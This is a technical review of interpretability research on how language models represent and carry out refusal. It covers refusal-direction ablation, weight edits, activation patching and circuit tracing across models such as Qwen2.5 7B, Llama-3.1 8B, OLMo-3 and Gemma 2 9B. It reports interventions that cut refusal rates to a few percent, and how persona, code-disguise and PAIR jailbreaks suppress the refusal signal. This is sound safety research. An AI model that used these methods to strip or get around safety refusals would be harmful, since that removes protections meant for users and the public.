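The effect is weaker in full replies. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran several tests in which the model wrote out its answers and a classifier labeled the refusals. Removing the direction at all layers cut the refusal rate from 94% to 6% in one test with 64 prompts, and from 98% to 31% (95% confidence interval 20% to 42%) in another of the same size. A smaller test, with 16 prompts, left no refusals. The first-token log-odds clearly overstated the effect, since they had suggested that refusals would practically disappear. The researchers give no full-reply result for removal at layer 15 alone. That is unlikely to work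 better than removal at all layers, so the true refusal rate is probably well above 2%.

A model can also refuse without using one of its usual openings. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that after removal at 74% depth, Gemma 2 9B's replies changed from first-person openings, such as "I cannot provide instructions", to impersonal warnings, such as "This is a dangerous request". A score based only on whether the first token is "I" would count that change as a success.

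Changing one layer was enough in Qwen2.5 7B under a stronger intervention. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction at layer 15, from both the prompt's tokens and each token the model generated. Refusals in full replies fell from 98% to 3%. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, likewise shifted refusal in three other models by adding or subtracting a vector at one middle layer. Unlike removal, subtraction can push the component along the direction well past zero, which may leave later layers less able to compensate.

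### Leaving out the best layer

A student project from July 2026 tested whether a model needs the layer with the most effective direction in order to refuse. It used Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and a layer sweep had found the strongest effect at layer 12. The student then compared three interventions on 100 harmful prompts, counting a success whenever the reply contained no refusal keyword. The table also gives the average first-token refusal score for each intervention and the approximate equivalent probability.

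| Intervention | Success rate | First-token score | Approximate chance of a refusal opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove layer 12's direction at every layer | 97% | −3.67 | 2% |
| Remove each layer's own direction at that layer | 97% | −0.98 | 27% |
| The same, but leave layer 12 alone | 98% | −0.96 | 28% |

Leaving out layer 12 made no difference to the result. The gap between 97% and 98% is a single prompt. The student read the replies that the keywords had flagged and found that they were compliant, including one that contained the word "illegally".

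Removing layer 12's direction everywhere lowered the first-token refusal score much more than removing a different direction at each layer, even though the replies were equally compliant. This may be because the model always picked the most likely next token, so it would usually choose another opening when a refusal opening had a 27% chance. Here the first-token score made the layer-by-layer removal look weaker than it was, the opposite of the error in Qwen2.5 7B.

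The result is only suggestive because it comes from a short project on a single model. Keyword scoring adds uncertainty, since the same keywords wrongly flagged 15 of 100 ordinary replies to harmless prompts as refusals.

The design also has a problem, because layer 12 doesn't have a normal refusal signal even when it is left out. The student had already removed layer 11's direction just before it. *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* reports that directions from the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 8B are closely aligned. When two directions are that similar, removing one removes most of the other.

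Suppose an activation extends 10 units along layer 12's direction only, and the directions for layers 11 and 12 have a cosine similarity of c. Removing layer 11's direction leaves 10 × (1 − c²) units along layer 12's. If c is 0.95, an invented but plausible value, less than 1 unit remains. Layer 12 can add to this, but the removal at layer 13 then strips most of what it added. So the test shows that the student did not need to intervene at layer 12, but not what would happen if layer 12 kept its normal signal while every other layer lost its own.

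### Sufficient without being necessary

Arditi and colleagues call their direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but those terms describe the direction, not the layer it came from. A layer is a sufficient source if removing a direction measured there from the whole model suppresses refusal. It would be a necessary source only if no other layer could supply a direction with the same effect.

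Layer 12 of Llama-3.1 8B seems to be a sufficient source but not a necessary one, since nearby layers can also supply effective directions. In *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, the most effective directions for the same model came from around layers 8 to 11, and the best produced compliance of about 80%. That project used different prompts and scoring, so its 80% isn't comparable with the 97% above.

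We would expect this of a signal that travels through the residual stream, because the same signal can be measured well at more than one layer. The best layer for measuring refusal may just be the one where the signal is strong and other differences between harmful and harmless prompts are small. The layers that first produced the signal could be much earlier.

The same reasoning applies to removing the signal. If refusal depends on a signal that passes through layer 15, removing it there will stop refusal, whether layer 15 computes the signal or just passes it on. When removing the signal at one layer stops refusal, this shows that the signal was present at that layer and that a later part of the model depended on it.

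A failed removal is just as hard to interpret, because models can compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another layer to make up part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. A layer can therefore contribute to a behavior normally and still look unnecessary when researchers remove it alone.

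Siu and colleagues saw similar redundancy in refusal. They removed the refusal direction from a large set of blocks, then exempted one block at a time. Success hardly changed in any of the four models, whichever block they exempted. Individual blocks started to matter only after they had cut the set down. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes an earlier method for finding backups that follows the same logic. Researchers first remove the main components, then check which of the remaining ones have become more important.

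Researchers can also test a layer by restoring its signal. After disabling the connections that build up the direction in Qwen2.5 7B, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu restored its normal value at layer 15 alone, and most of the refusal signal returned. This is good evidence that the value at layer 15 is enough to make this model begin a refusal, at least under the conditions of the test. Restoring the value at layer 14 or 16 might have worked as well, so the result doesn't show that layer 15 is unique.

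In some models, removing a single direction does not reliably stop refusal, even when it is removed throughout the model. *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* reports that removing the best layer's direction this way produced peak compliance of only 21% in Llama-3.2 1B and 15% in Llama-3.2 3B. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found removal less reliable in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models.

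## Why does a direction from one layer work at other layers?

Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, and later layers take the whole stream as input. Many parts of a model can therefore build up one signal over several layers, and the signal can keep roughly the same direction as it grows. A direction measured at one of those layers should work at the others. Experiments on several models support this account, although it fits one model badly.

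### One sum, many contributors

Researchers say that an attention or MLP block "writes" to the residual stream when it adds its output, and "reads" from the stream when it takes it as input. The stream's component along a direction r̂ is the sum of everything written along it so far:

r̂·x = r̂·(embedding) + sum of r̂·(output) over all earlier blocks

A later block that responds to r̂ receives only this total, so its input along r̂ is the same whether one block wrote 7 units or seven blocks wrote 1 unit each.

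The difference in means builds up in the same way, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

r(next layer) = r + (mean output of the layer's blocks on harmful prompts) − (mean output on harmless prompts)

So a layer that adds little can turn the direction only slightly. Suppose r has length 10 and the next layer adds 3 units at right angles to it. The new vector has length √109, or about 10.4, and its cosine similarity with the old one is 10/10.4, or 0.96. After five such layers, each adding 3 units in a new perpendicular direction, the similarity is still 0.83. If the layers add along r instead, the direction doesn't turn. Over many layers, or after one that adds a lot, the direction can turn so far that removing the old one has little effect.

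The same arithmetic shows why removing a direction everywhere is equivalent to editing the weights. In the proof by Arditi and colleagues, a block adds Wt to the stream, where W is its output matrix and t is the vector that W multiplies. Removing r̂ after that block gives

x' = (x − r̂(r̂·x)) + (Wt − r̂(r̂·Wt))

If earlier removals have already taken r̂ out of x, the first bracket equals x, and the removal changes only the block's new output. The result is the same as if the block had never written along r̂, so removing a direction at every layer has the same effect as stopping every part of the model from writing it.

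### A worked example

In a hypothetical model, layers 4, 5, 6 and 7 add 1, 3, 2 and 1 units along a refusal direction, respectively. Layer 8 reads the total, and the model refuses if the total is at least 4.

| Where researchers remove the direction | Units that layer 8 reads | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7 | Yes |
| After layer 4 | 6 | Yes |
| After layer 5 | 3 | No |
| After layer 6 | 1 | No |
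| After layer 7 | 0 | No |
| After layer 8 | 7 | Yes |
| After every layer | 0 | No |

Removing the signal after layer 4 is too early, because later layers still write enough of it to cause a refusal. Removing it after layer 8 is too late, because the model has already used it. Removal works in a window between the two, like the one at layers 14 to 17 of Qwen 1.8B. Removing the signal at every layer avoids having to find that window. In a real model, several layers may read the signal, and removing it everywhere affects all of them, so this usually has the strongest effect.

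The example also shows how every layer can contribute without any one of them looking necessary, even if no layer compensates for the loss of another. If researchers stop one layer from writing, at least 4 units remain and the model still refuses. If they stop all layers but one, at most 3 units remain and the model doesn't refuse. Exempting a single layer or block from the removal would therefore change little, as both the student project on Llama-3.1 8B and the 2026 experiments on individual blocks found.

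In real models, though, the amount each layer writes depends on what is already in the stream. A threshold in fixed units is also a simplification. Activations tend to get longer with depth, and most models rescale the stream before each block, so 4 units have less effect in a long vector than in a short one. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides each layer's difference in means by the average activation length at that layer before comparing models.

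### Which parts write the signal?

To find the blocks that write the direction, Siu and colleagues first removed it from the output of every block before the best layer, then stopped removing it from blocks where doing so made little difference. This left between 10 and 13 blocks in each of four models, or 28% to 48% of the blocks before that layer. Removing the direction from these blocks alone was 88% to 101% as effective as removing it from the residual stream at the best layer.

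Removing the direction only from the blocks the researchers had dropped had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 4B, it still succeeded 18% and 35% of the time, respectively, so these models seem to spread the signal over more blocks.

Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction in all four models, while MLP blocks made smaller ones over more layers. Two MLP blocks in Qwen3 4B made negative contributions. The selected blocks together accounted for only 50% to 63% of the direction, and many small contributions made up the rest. Each block put its largest values in different entries of the vector, so the direction comes from the sum of the blocks' contributions rather than from a set of entries that they all use.

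In Mistral and Qwen3, an attention block 7 to 10 layers before the best layer contributed more than many closer blocks. Siu and colleagues suggest that later blocks largely preserve what it writes. This is possible because each block adds its output to a running sum, but measuring one block's output doesn't test whether later blocks cancel it.

Attention blocks consist of many heads, each of which brings in information from earlier tokens in a different way. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues picked out the eight heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction. They then appended a string that stops the model from refusing. The heads' attention moved from the request to the string, and their contributions fell sharply. The stream's alignment with the direction dropped to about the level seen on harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length left it high. This is what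 the account predicts if the string stops the heads from writing the signal, but the experiment covered only one string and one model.

Other researchers have applied a direction in a different place from where they measured it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that further training can shift the layer where the search finds the direction. In a version of Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on medical data, the researchers took the direction from the original chat model and added it at the fine-tuned model's own best layer. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Changes on other tests were smaller and mixed.

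*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, adding the same vector to an attention block's output or to the residual stream reduced attacks by about the same amount, as expected, since the block's output is added to the stream. But a direction measured from the attention output worked as a defense, while one measured from the accumulated stream did not. Arditi and colleagues did induce refusal with stream directions in closely related Llama models, so this failure may depend on the paper's method, which applies the vector only when a detector flags the prompt.

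### Tracing the connections in Qwen2.5 7B

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced the signal through Qwen2.5 7B before and after layer 15, the direction's source layer. They worked with connections, where a connection is what one block's output contributes to a later block's input.

To find the connections that build up the signal, researchers ran the model on harmful prompts twice, first normally and then with the direction removed at every layer. They then gave a chosen set of connections their values from the normal run and all the others their values from the altered run. Using the normal values for 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections (0.27%) restored 98.8% of the lost component at layer 15.

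They then tested how much refusal depends on that component. This time they disabled the 3,000 highest-scoring connections by replacing their values with those from the altered run, and measured the average refusal log-odds on 64 prompts.

| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 4.943 |
| Random sets of connections disabled | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected connections disabled | −9.734 |
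| Selected connections disabled, component along the direction restored at layer 15 | 4.099 |
| Selected connections disabled, whole stream restored at layer 15 | 4.943 |

Restoring one number at each prompt token recovered (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734), or 94.2%, of the loss (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%). This result tests the account, while the last row is only a check, because restoring the whole stream has to restore the output. In the worked example, layer 8 responds only to the total, so setting the total back to 7 would restore refusal even with layers 4 to 7 disabled. Layer 15 of Qwen2.5 7B behaves in nearly the same way.

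Another set of connections carries the signal's effect to the output. Subtracting a multiple of the direction at layer 15 cut refusals to 3%. When the researchers let this change spread through only 8,000 of the 194,117 later connections, refusals still fell to 9%. Letting it spread through 8,000 random connections instead had no effect. Blocking the original 8,000 brought refusals back to 98%, while blocking a random set left them at 8%.

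Layer 15 was also a useful place to divide the model. The researchers joined a set of connections before that layer to another set after it, using 10,699 connections in total, and recovered 86% of the difference that removing the direction made. Tracing connections directly from input to output needed 21,605 to recover about as much. However, the joined version passes on the whole stream at layer 15, so the result doesn't show that passing on a single number would be enough.

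### Why one number may not be all of refusal

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say the 94.2% does not show that all natural refusal is one-dimensional. They created the damage by removing this direction, so every difference between the two runs comes from losing it. Restoring it should therefore repair much of the damage.

A harmful prompt and a harmless one differ in many other ways, and the model could use some of those differences to decide whether to refuse. The experiment can't detect them, because they are the same in both runs. It also tests only one model and scores only the likely first word of a reply.

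A better test of natural refusal would take matched harmful and harmless prompts and swap only the component along the direction. The researchers ran this kind of test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but not for refusal. They compared the model's preference between answers when it was told to be sycophantic and when it was told not to be. Swapping the component along a sycophancy direction removed 30% of the difference, swapping everything except that component removed 49%, and swapping the whole stream removed 81%.

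Yet subtracting the sycophancy direction roughly halved the model's sycophancy score, from 80 to 39. Researchers can therefore get a lot of control over a behavior from a direction that carries less than half of the information that normally produces it. Refusal may depend more on its direction than sycophancy does, but we can't tell from the 94.2% figure.

### A narrow channel before the reply

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions four models use at a template token just before the reply. The measure is the participation ratio, calculated from the variance of the activations along each of their main axes:

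(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

If activations vary equally along ten axes, the ratio is 10. If one axis has ten times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio falls to 3.3. The ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1 8B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. At the last token of the prompt's content, it was about 63 in OLMo, 97 in Llama and 42 in Qwen.

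Some narrowing is expected at a template token, because activations there vary only through what attention brings in. The ratio reflects everything that varies at that token, and the axes with the most variance dominate it, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions refusal uses. In OLMo-3, activations vary less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of random directions with a matching spread. This could help explain why removing the direction does little damage to other abilities.

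Many attention heads write along the refusal direction. The effect measured here is how much more they write along it than along comparable directions. In OLMo-3, the strongest head accounts for 12% of this effect and the top ten for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. The top ten are spread over layers 11 to 16, and one of them writes against refusal. MLP blocks supply 38% of what the model writes along the refusal direction at this token.

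These results come from a single-author preprint, and its main causal tests use only OLMo-3. That model is an awkward test case because it refused only 62% of harmful requests to begin with.

OLMo-3 also fits the simple account badly. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the stream at layer 16, refusals rose from 62% to 78%. The model switched from compliance to refusal on 33 of the 100 requests and from refusal to compliance on 17. Removing five random directions caused no switches.

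Ablation sets the component to zero, and one possible explanation is that zero is not a typical value for harmless requests in this model. Ablation would then move requests with a positive component away from refusal and those with a negative component toward it. Setting the component to its average over harmless requests instead, as Marshall and colleagues do, would test this idea.

Editing the weights of layer 19 alone, by contrast, cut refusals on the same requests from 57.5% to zero. This is also surprising, because the edit leaves in place everything that earlier layers have written. OLMo-3's refusals may depend heavily on what layer 19 adds. But the two experiments used different layers and prompt formats, so we can't tell from them why only one worked.

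### Where the direction comes from

Arditi and colleagues argue that post-training reuses a direction that already exists in the base model, the version produced by pretraining. They measured how closely the activations of four base models align with the refusal directions of the corresponding chat models. Alignment was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models.

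Later researchers have disputed this by computing the base model's own direction and comparing the two. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports very low cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama-3.1 8B. It also tests whether directions from earlier stages of training work in the final chat model.

| Direction used in the chat model | Harmful prompts refused after removing it | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
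|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From a version fine-tuned on example replies | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base direction was at least somewhat related to refusal. When the researchers added it to the version fine-tuned on example replies, that version refused 85% of harmless prompts.

Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the base and chat directions in OLMo-3. That is weak but probably not chance, since only 5% of comparable random directions exceed 0.07. Measurement noise can't explain the low value, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, so the base model was not gradually approaching the later refusal direction, and post-training seems to have created most of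 it.

Both sides could be partly right. With a similarity of 0.155, a base-model difference of length 10 extends 1.55 units along the chat direction. If activations vary little along that direction, this could be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, roughly as Arditi and colleagues saw. But removing the base direction from the chat model would leave 1 − 0.155², or about 98%, of a signal that lies along the chat direction, which would explain why removing it has so little effect.

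Post-training also changes which blocks push the model toward refusing. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. They converted the stream into word probabilities before and after each block to measure how much the block favored refusal words over compliance words. After post-training, the MLP blocks' total push toward refusal on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, was larger in all 18 pairs, and the attention blocks' was larger in 12. The final quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the positive MLP push in the typical base model and 64% after post-training. Post-training did not make harmful prompts systematically easier to tell from harmless ones, so it seems mainly to have linked refusal to information the models already had.

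Siu and colleagues found the largest contributions in attention blocks before the middle of the model, rather than in late MLP blocks, but they measured what builds up a direction at a middle layer. Weng and colleagues measured what makes refusal words more likely, which naturally favors layers near the output. Both findings could hold if attention supplies much of the signal by the middle layers and later MLP blocks turn it into the words of a refusal.

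Weng and colleagues' interventions support that sequence. Changing the output of earlier attention blocks shifted the final refusal score, and resetting later MLP blocks to their normal outputs undid much of the shift. The exact depth is less certain because they measured the base models without a chat template. When they gave six pairs identical inputs, the MLP increase remained, but its distribution across layers varied between models.

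## What does the model represent at each depth?

The layers might process a harmful request in three stages: detecting the harm, selecting refusal, and forming the wording of the refusal. Weng and colleagues studied early attention blocks, which fit the detection stage, and late MLP blocks, which fit the wording stage. Other experiments support this rough order, but the stages overlap, and the evidence for a separate selection stage is weak.

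The model's computation is ordered across tokens as well as layers. At layer 12, attention can bring a template token only what the vectors of earlier tokens contained after layer 11. It may copy an assessment of harm already computed at the message's tokens, or it may copy information about the words, which later layers use to compute the assessment at the template token. Researchers therefore have to specify both a layer and a token when they say where a model represents something.

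### Registering harm without refusing

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference in activations between these two groups could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Activations for the answered harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests at the last token of the message, but closer to those for answered harmless requests at the last token of the template. The refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The researchers therefore argue that the end of the message mainly encodes harmfulness and the end of the template mainly encodes refusal.

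They then computed a harmfulness direction at the message's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the two do different things.

Their solution was to change the question. They appended a request to say whether the instruction could cause harm, answering "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these typical results:

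| Instruction | Answer without steering | Answer after changing the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction moves the answer both ways, as expected if it represents the model's assessment of the request. The refusal direction produces "No" in both rows. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without changing the model's assessment.

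The test supports only part of that conclusion. The two directions clearly have different effects, but it is less clear what the refusal direction does to the model's assessment. If adding it had no effect on the assessment or anything else, the answer for a harmful instruction would have stayed "Certainly". The direction probably promotes negative words in general, including "No". If so, the model would have answered "No" in the harmless row whether or not its assessment changed, so that row can't show that the assessment stayed the same.

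If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it can stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report this for some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) and for models they fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. A developer could use the remaining harmfulness signal to detect harmful requests. In Qwen2, a detector built on this signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety classifier.

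Reblitz-Richardson found something similar for moral judgment in OLMo-3. Ablation had increased refusals in another test, but in this one removing the refusal direction cut them from 25% to zero, while the model's moral-judgment scores were 0.73 with the direction and 0.75 without it. Refusal also seems to draw on only part of the model's moral representation. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped larger and larger parts of that representation between the requests in 42 matched pairs, moral judgments responded more as the swapped part grew, but refusal responded little to anything beyond a single harm direction. In Llama-3.1 8B, by contrast, refusals responded to broader moral content.

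### How separate are the two signals?

Messages end in different tokens, and an activation at the end of a message partly reflects which token is there, which can distort measurements of harmfulness. Measuring at the template avoids this problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured harm directions at the end of the message in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the instruction's final token explained the readings. The paper therefore does not compare the refusal direction with the harm direction.

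Some harm signal remained after the researchers removed the average effect of each ending token. Readings from identically trained models then had a mean correlation of 0.74, about the same as for the refusal direction. The effect of ending tokens therefore doesn't refute the claim that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, but a difference between harmful and harmless prompts is good evidence of harmfulness only if their endings match.

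The separation between harmfulness and refusal also depends on depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B. They were most similar around layer 12, 38% of the way through the model, and least similar between layers 20 and 28. The two directions are therefore hardest to tell apart near the layer where other researchers found this model's most effective direction for removing refusal. This may help explain why *Behavior Beyond Text* found the two directions much more alike than Zhao and colleagues did, although the models and methods also differed.

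Chua and colleagues then measured successful jailbreaks at layer 27, where the directions are well separated. Prompts that gave the model a new persona kept the harm signal and suppressed the refusal signal. Prompts that disguised the request as code suppressed both. Prompts from PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active.

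The PAIR attacks succeeded, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal follows from this signal. It also conflicts with Weng and colleagues, who found that PAIR prompts kept some of the harm signal and produced only a weak push toward refusal words. Chua and colleagues projected activations onto two directions at one late layer, while Weng and colleagues combined harm probes on attention outputs with the effects of MLP blocks on refusal words. Both found that jailbreaks can separate the harm signal from the refusal signal, but they disagree about which one a given attack suppresses.

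Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal reappeared in the model's activations as the model wrote harmful content, even when the signal had been weak at the end of the prompt. For the persona and PAIR attacks, the refusal signal also returned, but too late to stop the reply.

### Does recognition lead to refusal?

Models seem to start distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones in early layers. Weng and colleagues trained probes to make this distinction from the output of each attention and MLP block. Averaged over layers, the probes performed better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs in all 36 models, half of them base models and half post-trained. Adding the attention outputs to the residual stream made the two kinds of prompt easier to separate, mainly in early layers, while adding the MLP outputs made almost no difference.

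To test whether the early signal was related to the late effect, Weng and colleagues matched 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones. While the model processed a harmless prompt, they replaced the outputs of selected attention blocks at the last token before the reply with those from the matching harmful prompt. They then repeated the test while holding selected later MLP blocks at their original outputs. If recognition affects refusal through those MLP blocks, holding them fixed should undo the change.

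| Model | Harmless prompts refused, out of 100 | After copying attention outputs | After also resetting later MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

For the first three models, this is the best evidence that an earlier signal leads to refusal through later MLP blocks. Resetting attention blocks at the same later depths removed much less of the shift in the refusal score, at most 19%, and in two models it made the shift larger. Qwen3.5 9B doesn't fit the pattern, because copying the attention outputs did not change how often it refused.

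The later stage doesn't seem to belong to a few specific layers. In Gemma 4 12B, resetting the chosen MLP blocks removed 82% of the shift, but resetting a random set of later ones removed 74%. The choice mattered more in Qwen3 8B, where the figures were 65% and 30%.

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found that a version of Llama-3 8B that skips some layers to save computation can represent a prompt as harmful and still fail to refuse it. A probe halfway through the model separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. But for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt's activations as harmful.

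They also restored skipped layers one at a time while the model processed the prompt. Restoring layer 18 or 20 cut the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 22%. Restoring layer 23 cut it only to 47%, and restoring layer 32, the last one, had no effect. The layers just after the midpoint therefore seem to help turn recognition into refusal, at least in a model that is already skipping some later layers. But skipping just one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in only six cases and left 170 refusals unchanged.

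None of this evidence shows where the model decides to refuse. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports that, on harmful prompts, activations become steadily more similar to the refusal direction up to the layer from which that direction was extracted. We would expect such a gradual increase if many blocks add to the signal, and it offers no natural place to locate the decision.

### From content to wording in Gemma 2 9B

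*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* tests the end of the sequence more directly, by removing information about harmful content at three of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. At each layer, the researchers switched off the 250 features most associated with harmful requests. A language model then rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5 and classified the reply as a refusal, a deflection or neither. A deflection changes the subject or framing without openly refusing.

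| Layer | Rise in compliance on harmful requests | Refusals | Deflections | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 31 | 0.75 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Removal at layer 9 had almost no effect. Removal at layer 20 increased compliance with harmful requests, but compliance rose by only 0.05 on questions about the model's own instructions, which Gemma also normally refuses.

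At layer 31, the effect on harmful requests was about as large as at layer 20, but compliance on the questions about the model's instructions rose too, by 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.35). The wording also shifted toward impersonal warnings. Different kinds of refusal could share the features for apologies and safety warnings found at this layer, in which case removing those features would affect more than one kind.

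The study used only 20 harmful prompts, so the difference in deflections between layers 20 and 31 is just two replies. It also tested only three layers, so the change from content to wording could happen almost anywhere between them.

A second experiment suggests that information about wording is already present halfway through the model. At layer 20, the researchers added a harmful-content direction while Gemma processed questions about its own instructions. Gemma kept refusing, but its use of terms about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.1 to 2.2. The count includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from different stock phrasing rather than more discussion of harm. Even so, the direction that affects whether the model refuses harmful requests also affects how it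 phrases a refusal, at the same layer.

Adding the direction at layer 31 does not give a fair comparison with layer 20. At layer 31, adding it at one and a half times its natural size turned all of the output to nonsense, while at layer 20 the output stayed coherent at twice the natural size.

### A 64-layer patching sweep

*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) used a different method, activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The paper applied it to all 64 layers of Qwen3.5-VL 27B to study why the model refuses a harmful claim less often when the claim is phrased as a question followed by "Yes" than when it is stated directly. The model refused 30% of 108 direct statements, 8% of the same claims as questions, and 19% of the questions followed by "Yes".

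They took 13 cases where the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. For each, they ran the question followed by "Yes" and replaced the whole residual stream at the last two prompt tokens with its value from the statement. They did this one layer at a time and measured how much of the difference in first-token scores disappeared.

| Layer patched | Relative depth | Median share of the difference closed |
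|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 | up to 38% | 3% or less |
| 33 | 52% | 13% |
| 37 | 58% | 40% |
| 45 | 70% | 47% |
| 48 | 75% | 60% |
| 50 | 78% | 80% |
| 51 to 60 | 80% to 94% | 87% to 89% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% |

A further 14 cases gave a similar curve. It would be easy to read the plateau as the place where the model refuses, but the method tends to give its highest values at late layers. The final vector at a token is

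x(final) = x(at the patched layer) + everything that later layers add

Patching replaces the first term. Later layers' additions depend partly on that term and partly on earlier tokens, which still hold the unpatched version of the prompt. After an early patch, attention can keep bringing in information from those tokens and overwhelm the change, but after a late patch there is little left to bring in. At layer 64 the patch must remove the whole difference, because the model computes its first word from the patched vector alone.

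The rise in the curve is therefore more informative than the plateau. Most of the difference between the two prompts reaches the last two tokens about 50% to 80% of the way through the model, but other tokens still matter after that. In a separate test on seven cases, Xu and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, from a question into a statement that the model refused. At layers 51 to 55, patching only the final token removed four or five of the refusals, while patching a stretch of 22 tokens removed all seven.

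Ablating a direction favors middle layers instead, because it works only after the model has written the signal and before it has used it. In the earlier worked example, ablating the direction after layer 8 is too late, but copying in the whole stream from a harmless prompt at that point would still stop the refusal, because it would also replace what layer 8 wrote in response to the signal. The two methods can therefore give very different depths for the same model, and both can be correct.

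Xu and colleagues also found that a refusal direction matters at layer 52, which is 81% of the way through the model. Restoring the statement's activations at that layer over the last 21 tokens brought back refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. Restoring only the part of the difference that matched the change from statement to question brought it back in 11. When they removed the refusal direction from that part at the last two tokens, refusal returned in only one case. The standard search excludes the last fifth of the model, including layer 52, so at least one model has a usable refusal direction that the search could not have selected.

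### Why separation does not guarantee control

In the same model, a simple classifier could tell the statements, questions and affirmed questions apart almost perfectly at every layer, including layer 1. Patching the last two tokens had almost no effect until after layer 24. A direction first predicted refusal with an AUROC above 0.95 at layer 31.

Unlike a classifier, an intervention works only if later layers respond to what it changes. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 units along a wording direction and by 2 units along a perpendicular direction that later layers use to refuse. The difference in means has length √104, or about 10.2, and points mostly along the wording direction. It separates the prompts cleanly, but adding 5 units along it moves the activation by only 5 × 2/10.2, or about 1 unit, along the refusal direction. An intervention can also fail because the model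 has already used the signal before that layer, or because later layers can recover it from other tokens.

Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, compared separation with control in Qwen3-VL 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They worked in its vision encoder, the part that converts an image into vectors for the language model. They computed a difference-in-means direction r̂ from unsafe and safe images, then changed every image token by

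x' = x + α r̂(r̂·x)

This multiplies the component along r̂ by 1 + α. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Component multiplied by | Layers 7–10: unsafe images | Layers 7–10: safe images | Layers 18–20: unsafe images | Layers 18–20: safe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 84% | 32% | 84% | 32% |
| 2 | 94% | 60% | 82% | 32% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 84% | 38% |
| 5 | 6% | 8% | 80% | 66% |
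| −1 | 82% | 30% | 82% | 26% |
| −3 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 20% |

At layer 20, safe and unsafe images separated along the direction with limited overlap. But changing the direction at layers 18 to 20 hardly affected how often the model refused unsafe images. The same kind of change at layers 7 to 10 moved that rate between 6% and 96%.

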